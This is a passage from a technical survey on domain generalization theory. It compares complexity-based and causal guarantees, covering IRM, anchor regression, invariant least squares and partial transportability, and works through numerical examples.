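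### Classes in which every model has nearly equal risk

The $1/\sqrt n$ term is there because a model's average risk over the training domains may differ from its average over all domains. If no model's risk changes much between domains, this difference is small however few training domains there are. Gouk and colleagues turn this into a theorem by measuring the distance between two domains. In its simplest form, the distance is the largest difference in risk that any model in the class shows between them:

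$$d(e,e')=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|R^e(f)-R^{e'}(f)\big| .$$

If this distance is at most $\sigma$ for every pair of domains, then

$$\mathbb E\big[R_{\text{avg}}(\hat f)\big]-R_{\text{avg}}(f^*)\le 2\,\text{Rad}_{mn}(\mathcal F)+\sigma .$$

In the proof, a model's risk in each training domain is within $\sigma$ of its risk in any other domain, so the gap for unseen domains is at most $\sigma$. Only the gap for unseen examples still requires a complexity term.

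If $\sigma=0$, the $1/\sqrt n$ term disappears. The next table shows how much this matters with 10,000 examples from each domain.

| Training domains $n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt{mn}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The same argument bounds the risk in any single domain of the family, so the training domains don't have to be random draws from $Q$. With five domains of 10,000 examples each, the sampling term for 95% confidence is 0.018. The general bound adds another 1.82 for the domains.

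If $\sigma$ is positive, more data does not remove it from this bound. The general bound still holds, and it is tighter once $1/\sqrt n$ falls below $\sigma$. Ignoring constants, that takes about 400 domains for $\sigma=0.05$.

Building invariance into the models can make $\sigma$ small. Suppose the domains differ only by a transformation of the inputs, such as a shift in an object's position in the picture. Gouk and colleagues call a class of models invariant up to $\varepsilon$ if no such transformation changes any model's risk by more than $\varepsilon$. For such a class, the distance between domains is at most $\varepsilon$, so the theorem applies with $\sigma=\varepsilon$.

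One experiment illustrates this with handwritten digits placed in a larger frame, where each of the 1,369 possible positions was a domain. Images were also rotated with some probability, by an angle specific to the domain. A convolutional network that averages its features over the whole picture ignores position by design. It needed very few training domains when rotations were rare, and more as they became common. A fully connected network, which has no built-in invariance to position or rotation, needed many more domains at every rotation probability. The total number of training images was the same throughout.

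The condition must hold for every model in the class, including the bad ones. Gouk and colleagues point out that a developer cannot use the training data to select the invariant models and then claim the better bound for them. For example, suppose each of 1,024 models errs on either 10% or 50% of cases in a domain, decided by an independent coin toss for each model and domain. After five training domains, about 32 of the models will have a risk of 10% in all five. They look like ideal equal-risk predictors, but each has an average-case risk of 30%, which more examples from the same five domains would not reveal.

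IRM and V-REx make exactly this kind of selection, so the theorem does not give them a faster rate. (Selecting with separate data is allowed, and there is research on learning approximately invariant features from unlabelled images.)

Even models that use only the label's causal parents can have risks that differ between domains. In the three-equation example with the label's noise variance held at 10, the rule $aX_1$ has a risk of $(1-a)^2v_1+10$, where $v_1$ is the variance of $X_1$. If $v_1$ changes between domains, only the rule with $a=1$ has the same risk in every domain. The class of all rules $aX_1$ is invariant only if the distribution of $X_1$ also stays the same, as it does when the domains differ only in the equation for $X_2$.

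Domains can also be close for reasons unrelated to causation. If two hospitals treat the same two groups of patients, one in a 60 to 40 split and the other in a 50 to 50 split, any model's error rates at the two hospitals will differ by at most 10 percentage points.

ERM benefits from this gain as much as any special method does. Gouk and colleagues also prove a lower bound for this setting. With few domains and a rich class, it is about $\sigma/4$, compared with $\sigma$ in the upper bound, so a better algorithm could improve on ERM's guarantee by a constant factor at most.

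### Domains with the same possible inputs

If the label's equation stays fixed, a developer who knows the label's causal parents and uses only those faces covariate shift, so the lower bound for covariate shift still applies, including its $1/\sqrt n$ term. A new domain may consist of an input that has never come up, and knowing that the equation is fixed does not reveal its output for that input.

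Gouk and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no example is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another. ERM's excess risk is then at most

$$2\rho\,\text{Rad}_{mn}(\mathcal F)+(\rho-1)\,\mathbb E\big[\hat R(\hat f)\big],$$

where $\hat R(\hat f)$ is the trained model's training loss. The reason is that a model's mistakes can become at most $\rho$ times as common in a new domain. A model that makes no mistakes in one domain makes none in any other.

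This bound has no $1/\sqrt n$ term and involves no causal graph, but its second term shrinks with more data only if the training loss does. With $\rho=2$, that term adds only 0.01 when the training loss is 1%, but about 0.25 when a quarter of the labels are random errors that the model cannot fit. Gouk and colleagues conclude that data from a single domain is enough if the class contains the true labelling function, but this follows from the theorem only when the labels are noise-free.

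Colored MNIST shows how the bound can become useless. Images whose colour disagrees with their label make up 10% of the second training domain and 90% of the test domain, so $\rho$ is at least 9. A model that follows colour has a training error of 15%, and the second term is at least $8\times0.15=1.2$. (Colored MNIST is not a case of covariate shift, but the proof uses only the bound on $\rho$.)

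### How many examples IRM needs

IRM has to select invariant models from a class that also contains non-invariant ones, so a guarantee for it has to cover that selection. Ahuja and colleagues analyse a version that minimises the training risk among models whose IRMv1 penalty is at most $\varepsilon$. They measure sample size by the total number of examples, $N=mn$, and assume a finite number $K$ of candidate models for simplicity.

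Under covariate shift, the best predictor from all the inputs is already invariant, so ERM and IRM have the same target. Let $L$ be a limit on the loss and $L'$ a limit on its derivative in the penalty. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$N_{\text{ERM}}=\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta},\qquad N_{\text{IRM}}=\max\left(\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4K}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta\right).$$

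With a million candidate models, $L=L'=1$, $\nu=\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give about 56,000 examples for ERM and 58,000 for IRM, so IRM has no advantage here. Neither formula contains a $1/\sqrt n$ term, because the theorem assumes that the model class contains the true conditional mean and that every domain covers all possible inputs.

The two methods part ways when the inputs include effects of the label, or when a hidden common cause links an input to the label's noise. ERM then converges to the wrong coefficients however much data it has. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM's coefficients $\hat v$ satisfy

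$$\lVert\hat v-v^*\rVert^2\le\varepsilon\quad\text{if}\quad N>\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta},$$

where $v^*$ is the causal rule. The distance itself is therefore at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and it falls only as the fourth root of the sample size. Halving it takes 16 times as many examples. With the same million models and $L'=1$, 50,000 examples guarantee a distance of about 0.27.

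This is slow, but the corresponding guarantee for ERM under covariate shift is just as slow. Both are upper bounds and probably loose, since the coefficients in ordinary linear regression converge like $1/\sqrt N$.

The squared distance falls like $1/\sqrt N$, but whether the excess risk falls as fast depends on the new domain. In the running example with label noise of variance 10, suppose the rule is $X_1+0.1X_2$ instead of $X_1$. If $X_2$ is independent noise of variance 10, the risk rises from 10 to 10.1, in proportion to the square of the wrong weight. If an intervention replaces the equation for $X_2$ with $X_2\leftarrow X_1-Y$, the risk rises to 12.1, because $X_2$ now adds to the error from the label noise. For small weights, this increase is roughly proportional to the weight itself, so the bound on excess risk in the worst domain can fall as slowly as $N^{-1/4}$.

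The theorem also requires many domains. Its condition is a stricter form of Arjovsky and colleagues' general position for representations of rank 1. General position at that rank takes at least $2d$ domains for $d$ inputs, or 40 for 20 inputs. For polynomial models of degree $p$, the number must grow like $d^p$, or on the order of 400 for quadratic models with 20 inputs. The theorem excludes the all-zero rule by assumption, because that rule would also pass the penalty.

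Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM and ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. Neither method was clearly better under covariate shift. IRM had a lower test error in the other three versions, where ERM's error stayed high even with more data. But when a hidden common cause linked colour to the label, IRM misclassified 45% of test images, compared with 70% for ERM, and so was only slightly better than guessing.

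### A faster rate for linear regression

The strongest support for the remark of Li and colleagues comes from Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*. Their method chooses a coefficient vector $v$ for $d$ observed variables by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{e=1}^nR^e(v)+\gamma\sum_{j:\,v_j\ne0}\ \frac1n\sum_{e=1}^n\Big(\mathbb E^e\big[(Y-v^\top X)X_j\big]\Big)^2 .$$

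The penalty is zero if, in every domain, the prediction error is uncorrelated with each variable the rule uses. This condition is stricter than IRMv1's rescaling check. In the running example, the causal rule has zero penalty and every rule that uses $X_2$ has a positive penalty, because the best coefficients for such rules differ between the two domains.

Fan and colleagues prove that, if the problem is well-conditioned and each domain has enough examples, the error is with high probability at most of the order

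$$\lVert\hat v-v^*\rVert\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{mn}}+\frac dm .$$

For ten variables and five domains of 10,000 examples each, the two terms are 0.014 and 0.001. With two domains they are 0.022 and 0.001. Both terms go to zero as the number of examples per domain, $m$, grows, even if there are only two domains. The general complexity bound never falls below its $1/\sqrt n$ term, which shrinks only as the number of domains, $n$, grows.

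The second term does not depend on $n$ because the penalty squares an average that is noisy in every domain. Squared noise is never negative, so it does not cancel across domains. In this example, the first term is larger up to 1,000 domains, and in that range the error shrinks at the usual rate for linear regression on all the pooled data.

The theorem about coefficients also has consequences for the worst-case risk. If the label's mean given its causal parents is unchanged and the variances stay below a limit, the causal rule again has the lowest worst-case risk. For other rules, Fan and colleagues show that the excess worst-case risk is at most a multiple of the squared distance from $v^*$ plus a multiple of the weight on variables outside the causal set. For a fixed number of variables, this excess therefore shrinks at least as fast as the error in the coefficients.

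The assumptions behind these results exclude the hard cases of covariate shift. The label's mean must be a linear function of its parents, and the inputs must vary in every direction within each domain, which rules out a domain with a single repeated input. One domain would therefore be enough to estimate the coefficients if the developer knew which variables were the parents. The other domains serve to identify the parents. This requires the best regression coefficients to differ between at least two domains for every set of variables that includes a spurious one. A variable is spurious here if it correlates with the label's noise in the pooled data. The label's noise may vary between domains.

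How quickly the method works in practice also depends on how different the domains are. Suppose the effect is $X_2\leftarrow cY+N_2$, with a different multiplier $c$ in each of two domains. The penalty weight $\gamma$ that the theorem requires is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{c_1+c_2}{c_1-c_2}\right)^2 .$$

The factor $\gamma$ is 9 for multipliers of 1 and 2, but about 1,500 for 1.9 and 2. The bound on the error is proportional to $\gamma$, so it is about 170 times larger for the more similar pair.

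In the three-equation example, the causal rule has the lowest objective value once $\gamma$ exceeds about 160. The theorem's threshold is about 1.7 million, because the coefficients of $X_2$ in the two domains, 20/21 and 40/41, are so close. The rate still holds in this example, but its constant makes the bound useless for any realistic amount of data.

Simulation results are much better than these constants suggest. Fan and colleagues simulated two domains with twelve variables, three of which were causes of the label. The squared error of pooled least squares stayed at about 4 however many examples it had. Their method's error was about 0.1 with 200 examples per domain and kept falling with more. Invariant causal prediction still missed true causes with 1,000 examples per domain. IRM's estimates were only slightly closer to the true coefficients than those of pooled least squares, even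 though its penalty weight was chosen using the true coefficients. All the data came from one simulated model, so this is limited evidence about other problems.

The exact algorithm's running time grows exponentially with $d$. An approximation based on gradient descent handled 70 variables in further simulations, but the theorem does not cover it.

### Invariance in most new domains

In *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022) combine structural equations with random draws of domains. They assume that the equations are linear and that the interventions for both training and new domains are drawn from one distribution. They ask whether a set of variables that is approximately invariant in the training domains will remain so in a new one.

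With $d$ variables, on the order of $d^4/\delta'$ training domains are enough for invariance to hold in a new domain with probability $1-\delta'$. The share of new domains in which invariance fails therefore shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training domains. This is much like the fraction of bad domains in the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, which needs no structural equations. But for ten variables and a 5% failure rate, the formula gives 200,000 domains before any constant factor. The number no longer depends on $d$ if the interventions affect only a fixed, small set of variables and each of these has few causes.

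Unlike the identification results, this theorem does not exclude coincidences. Two causal paths might cancel in every training domain and make the wrong variables look invariant, but they would then probably cancel in most new domains from the same distribution too. However, the theorem guarantees only approximate invariance, and an invariant rule can still have a high risk.

### One domain and a hidden common cause

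Li and colleagues gave Janzing's causal analysis in *Causal Regularization* (2019) as their example. It considers a single domain with unlimited data. A hidden variable $Z$ influences both the inputs and the label, so a regression that predicts well may mispredict what happens when someone sets the inputs. For instance, if wealth affects both diet and health, a model that predicts health from diet would incorrectly estimate the effect of changing a person's diet.

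Janzing compares two risks of a model $f$. The observational risk $R(f)$ is the ordinary one. The interventional risk $R_{\text{do}}(f)$ applies when someone sets the inputs at random, with the same distribution as before but independently of $Z$. The label is $Y=Y'+c^\top Z$, where $Y'$ depends on the inputs and the vector $c$ points in a random direction. With squared error, all models in the class then satisfy

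$$R_{\text{do}}(f)\le R(f)+2b\sqrt{\frac{q\,V\,(d_{\text{corr}}+1)}{\ell}}$$

except with a probability of at most $e^{(d_{\text{corr}}+1)(1-q+\ln q)/2}$. The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\ell$ is the number of independent components of the hidden cause, each with variance 1.
- $V$ is the variance that the hidden cause adds to the label.
- $b$ is a limit on the root-mean-square difference between any model in the class and the true effect of the inputs.
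- $d_{\text{corr}}$, the correlation dimension, is the number of independent directions in which the models' predictions can correlate with $Z$.
- $q$ is any number above 1, and a larger $q$ gives more confidence but a weaker bound.

(The published formula lacks the factor 2, because of a slip in expanding a square, and gives the probability of failure as that of success.)

The difference between the two risks depends on how well $c$ lines up with the correlations between the model's errors and $Z$. Those correlations lie in a subspace of at most $d_{\text{corr}}+1$ dimensions. The proof relies on the fact that a random direction in a space with many more dimensions is almost perpendicular to that subspace.

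With $b=V=1$, $d_{\text{corr}}=9$ and $q=3$, the failure probability is 1.1%. The bound then adds 1.10 to the observational risk if the hidden cause has 100 components, 0.35 if it has 1,000 and 0.11 if it has 10,000. The largest possible difference is 2, so the bound is informative only if the hidden cause has more than 30 components.

In this bound, the number of hidden components $\ell$ takes the place of the sample size. The bound contains neither $n$ nor $m$, so it is not a faster rate in either. Collecting more data cannot reduce the extra term, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. The bound also has its own complexity term, $d_{\text{corr}}$, so simpler classes again have better guarantees. Janzing considers the result mainly qualitative, because $\ell$, $d_{\text{corr}}$ and $b$ are all unobserved.

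The parallel with sample size suggests that a penalty on large weights might reduce the effect of a hidden cause, just as it reduces overfitting. Janzing tested this in simulations with 30 inputs and 1,000 examples. One method estimated the strength of the confounding and set the penalty accordingly. With ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights, this method clearly beat both unpenalised regression and the all-zero rule in 69% of runs, compared with only 8% for cross-validation. Cross-validation tests predictions on data with the same hidden cause, so it doesn't reveal the confounding.

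Janzing conjectured that causal models generally need a stronger penalty than predictive ones. Chennuru Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, worked out when this is true for ridge regression in a linear model. Let $v^*$ be the causal coefficients and $\Gamma$ the part that the hidden cause adds, so that ordinary regression converges to $\tilde v=v^*+\Gamma$. They define the confounding strength as

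$$\zeta=\frac{\Gamma^\top\tilde v}{\lVert\tilde v\rVert^2}.$$

The best penalty for the causal task is stronger than for prediction if $\zeta$ is positive and weaker if it is negative. In the negative case, the hidden cause masks part of the true effect, and shrinking the coefficients makes this worse. At $\zeta\ge1$ the best penalty is infinite, which sets every coefficient to zero regardless of the data. The conjecture holds if the causal and confounding coefficients point in independent random directions, because $\zeta$ is then between 0 and 1 when there are many dimensions.

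With unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ gives $\tilde v/(1+\lambda)$. The point on this line closest to $v^*$ is $(1-\zeta)\tilde v$, so for $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 the best penalty is

$$\lambda=\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}.$$

For example, suppose the causal coefficients are $v^*=(1,0)$ and $\Gamma=(0,1)$. Ordinary regression converges to $(1,1)$, at a squared distance of 1 from $v^*$. Here $\zeta=\tfrac12$ and the best penalty is 1, which shrinks the coefficients to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and halves the squared distance. More data from this domain would not remove the remaining half.

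Even this improvement depends on knowing $\zeta$. Causal models with different values of $\zeta$ can produce the same observations, so estimating $\zeta$ from a single domain requires a further assumption, such as that the coefficients have random directions.

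## How far the causal assumptions reach

Li and colleagues call causal bounds "much more restricted" in applicability than their own complexity bound. Their bound allows domains to differ in any way, whereas a causal guarantee requires ruling out some changes in advance. But the complexity bound also restricts where the domains come from.

### What a causal guarantee has to assume

Causal guarantees assume that all domains share the same structural equations, except where interventions change them. Some systems, however, have no fixed order of causes. Heating a gas in a sealed tank raises its pressure, while heating it under a freely moving piston raises its volume. The ideal gas law holds in both cases, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that it is hard to write as a structural equation model because it is unclear what causes what. They argue from this that invariance is more basic than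 a causal graph. Even if they are right, theorems that assume a causal graph don't apply to systems like this one.

**The label's equation** also has to stay the same in a new domain. Suppose half of a country's hospitals diagnose a disease when a blood marker exceeds 100 and the other half when it exceeds 120, and 10% of patients everywhere fall in between. Those patients' labels then depend on the hospital, so no representation of the marker gives an invariant predictor. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this annotation shift, attributes it to differences in annotation policy or annotators' experience, and warns that correcting it may require relabelling some of the data.

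The label's equation can change between domains even when they define the label the same way. Müller, in *Robustness and Domain Generalization*, gives the example of early COVID-19 fatality rates, which were higher in Italy than in China overall but lower in Italy within every age group. Italy's population was older, which changed the inputs, and its health care was better, which changed the relation between age and death. A model fitted in one country to predict death from age would be wrong in the other at every age.

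**Hidden common causes** have to be absent or limited. Müller's example here is the effect of smoking during pregnancy on birth weight, where unobserved characteristics of the mother may influence both. A small model from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, makes the difficulty precise:

$$H\leftarrow N_H,\qquad X\leftarrow A+H+N_X,\qquad Y\leftarrow X+2H+N_Y .$$

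All noise variances are 1, $H$ is hidden, and $A$ is $1$ in the first domain and $-1$ in the second. The best prediction from $X$ is $2X-1$ in the first domain and $2X+1$ in the second, so $X$ does not give an invariant predictor. Discarding $X$ does not give one either, because the average label is $1$ in the first domain and $-1$ in the second. The causal rule "predict $X$" has a risk of 5 in both domains and after any intervention on $X$, yet it does not meet IRM's definition of an invariant predictor. The linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues excludes this case by requiring the stable features to be independent of the label's noise.

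Finally, the model must be able to **recover the stable features** from the input. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* therefore requires that, in the data, two different values of the stable features produce the same input only if they imply the same label distribution. An X-ray in which a rib hides the tumour violates this condition. The paper also assumes that the training domains together cover every value of the stable features, which fails if the training hospitals treat only severe cases and the new one treats mild cases.

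The class of models also has to be rich enough. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example $Y=X^2$, where $X$ is normally distributed around 0 with a variance that differs between domains. The only invariant rule of the form $aX$ always predicts 0, even though $X$ is the only cause of $Y$.

### What the training domains cannot certify

Data from the training domains can refute a claim that a rule is invariant, but can't establish that the claim holds in a domain outside the set. Even if a rule passes every test of invariance in ten hospitals, with unlimited data from each, an eleventh hospital could still label every patient the opposite way.

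Arjovsky and colleagues split the argument for a guarantee into two steps. If a predictor is invariant across all domains and has low training error, ordinary error bounds imply that its error is also low in new domains. The harder step is showing that invariance across the training domains implies invariance across all domains. They prove this for linear problems, but only by assuming that the label depends on certain hidden features in the same way in every domain, including unseen ones. They also tried to formulate a nonlinear version of their diversity condition and prove that it almost always holds, but did not succeed.

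Random sampling can provide a partial guarantee of invariance. If a rule fixed in advance is invariant in 10 randomly drawn domains, we can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 26% of all domains. With 100 domains, the limit is 3%. But the main assumption, that domains are drawn at random, comes from the complexity view, and the guarantee never covers every domain.

A developer can also create misleading evidence when dividing data into domains. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so every rule looks invariant across them. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy a real invariance. In the three-equation example with $s=10$, suppose we put examples with positive $X_2$ in one domain and those with negative $X_2$ in another. At $X_1=0$, the average label is about 2.4 in the first domain and $-2.4$ in the second, so the causal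 rule would fail an invariance test even though the equations are the same in both domains.

### Whether images cause their labels

Even for handwritten digits, researchers disagree about which relation should stay fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues treat digit recognition as anticausal because the writer's intention produces the image, so the distribution of images for each digit should stay fixed. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) traces the idea to the observation that many classifiers seemed to predict causes from their effects.

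The IRM paper takes the opposite position in its closing dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma. Eric replies to Schölkopf that most supervised learning predicts human annotations. An annotator looks at the pixels and produces a label, so the image causes the label. Datasets often combine several annotators' answers to make the label nearly deterministic. If all domains share this process, the label's distribution given the image is stable across them. Irma concludes that ERM then has a good chance of succeeding, which would explain its past success. She sees more need for invariance where the label does not come from the image, as when the input is an X-ray and the label comes from a biopsy.

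An experiment in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) fits Eric's position. People viewed images of altered digits and said whether each contained a particular digit. The alterations could turn a 9 into something resembling a 0. If altering the image changes the answer, the image causes the answer, whichever digit the writer intended.

The main empirical argument for the anticausal view comes from semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to a small labelled set. If the inputs cause the label, their distribution should contain no information about the mechanism that produces the label, so unlabelled examples should not help. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this prediction in results from three earlier studies, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language tasks. Lu and colleagues, who describe the anticausal view as dominant,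 cite the many experiments in which unlabelled images improved classification.

This evidence does not settle the dispute, because unlabelled images could help even if an annotator produced every label. Writers' images fall into clusters, one for each digit, and annotators sort them into the same clusters.

Müller resolves much of the disagreement by asking where the label came from. If it came from an autopsy, the disease caused both the scan and the label, and the problem is anticausal. If a doctor read the label off the scan, the scan caused the label. The same images can belong to either kind of problem. There is also a third kind: if someone writes a digit and records which digit they meant, their intention causes both the image and the label.

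The difference matters for ambiguous images but has little practical effect on a dataset of clear ones. Suppose a scrawl is equally likely to come from someone writing a 1 and someone writing a 7. If both digits are equally common, there is a 50% chance that the writer meant a 7. Where 7s are four times as common as 1s, the chance is 80%. An annotator who sees only the scrawl would presumably give the same answer in both places. Now suppose an image is a clear 7, a thousand times more likely to come from someone writing a 7 than from someone writing a 1. If 1s go from being equally common to four times as common as 7s, the chance that the writer meant a 7 falls only from 99.9% to 99.6%.

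The annotation view also fails if annotators in different domains follow different rules, as they do in the hospitals with different thresholds. The anticausal view fails if the same label produces different kinds of image in different domains. *Causality matters in medical imaging* uses the term "manifestation shift" for a change in how a disease appears, and says that correcting for it requires strong assumptions about the form of the change.

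In the original Colored MNIST, the program picks the colour after flipping the label, so the colour is an effect of the final label but the shape is not. This makes the dataset neither purely causal nor purely anticausal. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) treats a version of it as anticausal, with the digit label producing the coloured image.

### What the complexity bounds assume instead

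Under the two-level sampling model, training domains and future domains are independent draws from the same distribution $Q$. Many real collections violate this. Hospitals that volunteer for a study may be larger and better equipped than those that don't. Fifty hospitals from five chains may share equipment and rules within each chain, so they provide less information than fifty independent draws. PACS, a common benchmark, has four hand-picked domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. It is hard to say what population of image styles they represent.

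Future domains can also come from a different distribution. The grass detector described earlier has an average error of 9.25% when beaches make up 5% of domains. If its maker expands along the coast and beaches become 40% of domains, the average rises to 39%. The bound was correct for the original $Q$, but it doesn't apply to the new distribution.

Li and colleagues mention an alternative to random draws in which an adversary picks each new domain, but that analysis limits the adversary to mixtures of a fixed, finite set of domains and assumes unlimited data from each.

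Nobody can verify from training data that future domains will come from $Q$ or that the label's equation will stay fixed. A developer can sometimes make the sampling assumption true, for instance by choosing clinics at random from a national register and using the model only in clinics on that register, but has no comparable way to keep the label's equation fixed.

| | Causal guarantee | Complexity bound |
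|---|---|---|
| How domains may differ | only by permitted interventions | in any way |
| How the training domains arise | in any way, if they differ enough | as random draws from $Q$ |
| Hidden common causes | absent or limited | unrestricted |
| What it limits | the worst risk in a stated set of domains | the average risk over $Q$ |
| Training domains needed | sometimes two | at least 17 for the sampling term to fall below 1 |

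The complexity bound covers some problems that have no invariant predictor, such as the hospitals with two diagnostic thresholds. Any cut-off between 100 and 120 has an average error of 5%, and ERM can find one from a random sample of hospitals. We can define a distribution over any family of domains, including one generated by structural equations. If the domains are random draws and the loss is bounded, the bound applies without further knowledge of how the domains differ. In this sense Li and colleagues are right that it covers more problems.

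The causal assumptions place fewer restrictions on how domains are sampled. They let a developer choose the training domains by hand and use the model in a domain that $Q$ would almost never produce, such as one that sets $X_2$ to a million. An average-case bound gives no guarantee for any particular domain of that kind, however small the average risk. Neither set of assumptions implies the other. A developer who needs to limit the risk in every domain in a stated set can't replace the causal guarantee with a tighter average-case bound.

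### Anchor regression

Interventions of unlimited size are rare in practice, and protecting against them is expensive. Anchor regression protects against shifts up to a chosen size. The anchor $A$ is a variable that no other variable in the model influences, such as the domain an example came from. For a linear rule with coefficients $b$, write $r=Y-b^\top X$ for the error and $\bar r_A$ for its average in domain $A$. The method minimises

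$$\mathbb E\big[(r-\bar r_A)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\bar r_A^{\,2}\big].$$

The first term measures how much errors vary within domains, and the second measures how far each domain's average error is from zero. With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to errors specific to a domain.

For linear structural equations, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the largest risk over a set of shifts that add a constant to some of the equations. The shifts must act in the same directions as the differences between training domains, and $\gamma$ limits their squared size relative to those differences.

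In their example with the hidden cause $H$, the method protects against replacing $A$ by any $t$ with $t^2\le\gamma$. We can solve it by hand. The best coefficient is $\frac{4+\gamma}{2+\gamma}$, and the risk of a rule $bX$ is

$$(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2(1+t^2)+1 .$$

| Rule | Coefficient | Risk at $t=0$ | Risk at $t=1.8$ | Risk at $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0$ | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| $\gamma=1$ (pooled least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
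| $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| $\gamma\to\infty$ (causal rule) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal rule beats the rule with $\gamma=5$ only for shifts larger than about 3.5, more than three times the shifts in training.

Anchor regression also allows the domain to affect the label or a hidden cause directly. Suppose $A$ shifts $H$ instead of $X$ in the same equations. The causal rule's risk is then $5+4t^2$, which is 21 at $t=2$. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ gives a coefficient of 2.71 and a risk of 4.3 at the same $t$. The causal rule is the wrong choice at every $t$ because it protects against interventions on $X$, and the intervention here is on $H$.

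Anchor regression is also linked to randomly drawn domains. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show, without assuming structural equations, that it minimises a quantile of the risk across values of the anchor if the variables are normally distributed. Setting $\gamma$ to 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the risk, which is similar to the quantile objective of Eastwood and colleagues.

Anchor regression's guarantee covers only a narrow class of changes. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) notes that the method only uses shifts in averages, and proposes one that also uses changes in the noise. In the three-equation example, all variables have mean 0 in both training domains, so the average error of every linear rule is also 0. Anchor regression therefore gives the same answer as ERM for any positive $\gamma$, with a coefficient of 15/16 on the effect $X_2$.

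Gains on real data have been modest. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), a nonlinear version of anchor regression predicted blood creatinine 24 hours ahead. On four unseen datasets, its squared error was about 1% lower than without the extra penalty, and at a children's unit it was about 3% lower.

### Bounds from a partly known causal graph

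A developer who can't write down the equations may still know which of them a new domain could change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) argues that even such basic information can help in choosing a strategy. Partial transportability, the method of Jalaldoust and colleagues, uses this information to bound a classifier's risk in the new domain. The developer supplies a causal graph and, for each training domain, a list of the variables whose equations might differ in the new domain. The method then searches for the highest risk the classifier could have under any structural equation model that fits the graph, the lists and the training data.

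For variables with finitely many values, this search is manageable. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no parent can respond to it in only four ways: always 0, always 1, copy the parent or reverse it. A hidden selector determines which response applies to each example. If two domains share the variable's equation, the selector must have the same distribution in both. The new domain can combine equations from different training domains. For larger problems, neural networks replace the equations.

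In their example with ten causes, a variable $W$ records whether the label was flipped, and $Z$ is an effect. When the equations for $W$ and the causes may change, their program found a worst-case error of about 90% for the predictor that uses the causes and $W$, and about 5% for the predictor that uses only $Z$. Both figures are below the true worst case. In a domain where $W$ always records the opposite of the truth, the first predictor is always wrong, and the second predictor's error can reach 10% because $Z$ copies $W$ one time in ten. That 10% is still below the causal predictor's 20%, but a search that stops early understates the risk, so its result is not a guarantee.

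Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the search to train classifiers. On Colored MNIST, they allowed only the colour's equation to change and repeatedly added the worst domain found so far to the training data. The first such domain led the classifier to rely on colour, and the next reversed the colours. Trained on both, the classifier ignored colour and reached a worst-case error of about 25%, the best possible. Their ERM and IRM models had worst-case errors of about 95% and 65%. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, because only it was given the information that colour was unreliable.

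Once the graph and lists are fixed, more data from the training domains does not remove the remaining uncertainty. The limit may be too high to be useful if the label's equation might differ from its form in every training domain, and it may be wrong if a list omits an equation that does change.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* examines which conditions a developer should protect when there are too few domains to guarantee success. It defines success as a model that is optimal in every domain, and finds two necessary conditions. The model must be optimal in every training domain, and its representation must keep all the information in the input about the stable features, though it may keep other information too.

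These conditions become sufficient, given recoverable stable features and training data that cover all their values, if any one of the following also holds:

- The representation depends only on the stable features.
- The training domains cover every combination of stable and spurious features.
- The model stays optimal under every transformation of the input that leaves the stable features unchanged.

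A developer with few training domains can't verify the sufficient conditions. Methods that push a model towards meeting those conditions may still help by ruling out bad models, but they can also rule out every good one. Suppose horns and body shape each identify a cow perfectly in the training pictures. An information bottleneck may keep only the horns, since they are enough there, and the model then fails on a hornless breed. On PACS, raising the strength of a bottleneck penalty from 1 to 100 lowered average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%, and accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%. Combining separately trained models reduces this risk, because one may keep the horns and another the shape.

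The requirement to be optimal in every training domain follows from the paper's definition of success, and it is too strict for some of the problems that motivated IRM. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a classifier that ignores colour is not optimal in either training domain. The same is true of the causal rule in the three-equation example. The analysis avoids such cases by assuming that the stable features contain all the information the input has about the label. Under this assumption, the input cannot include effects of the label that add to that information.

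## What experiments show about invariance and pooled training

Researchers can't verify the assumptions behind either kind of guarantee beforehand, but they can take data with known domains, hold one domain out, train both kinds of model on the rest, and compare them on the held-out domain. The best-known comparison found that ERM was hard to beat, though researchers still disagree about what it measured.

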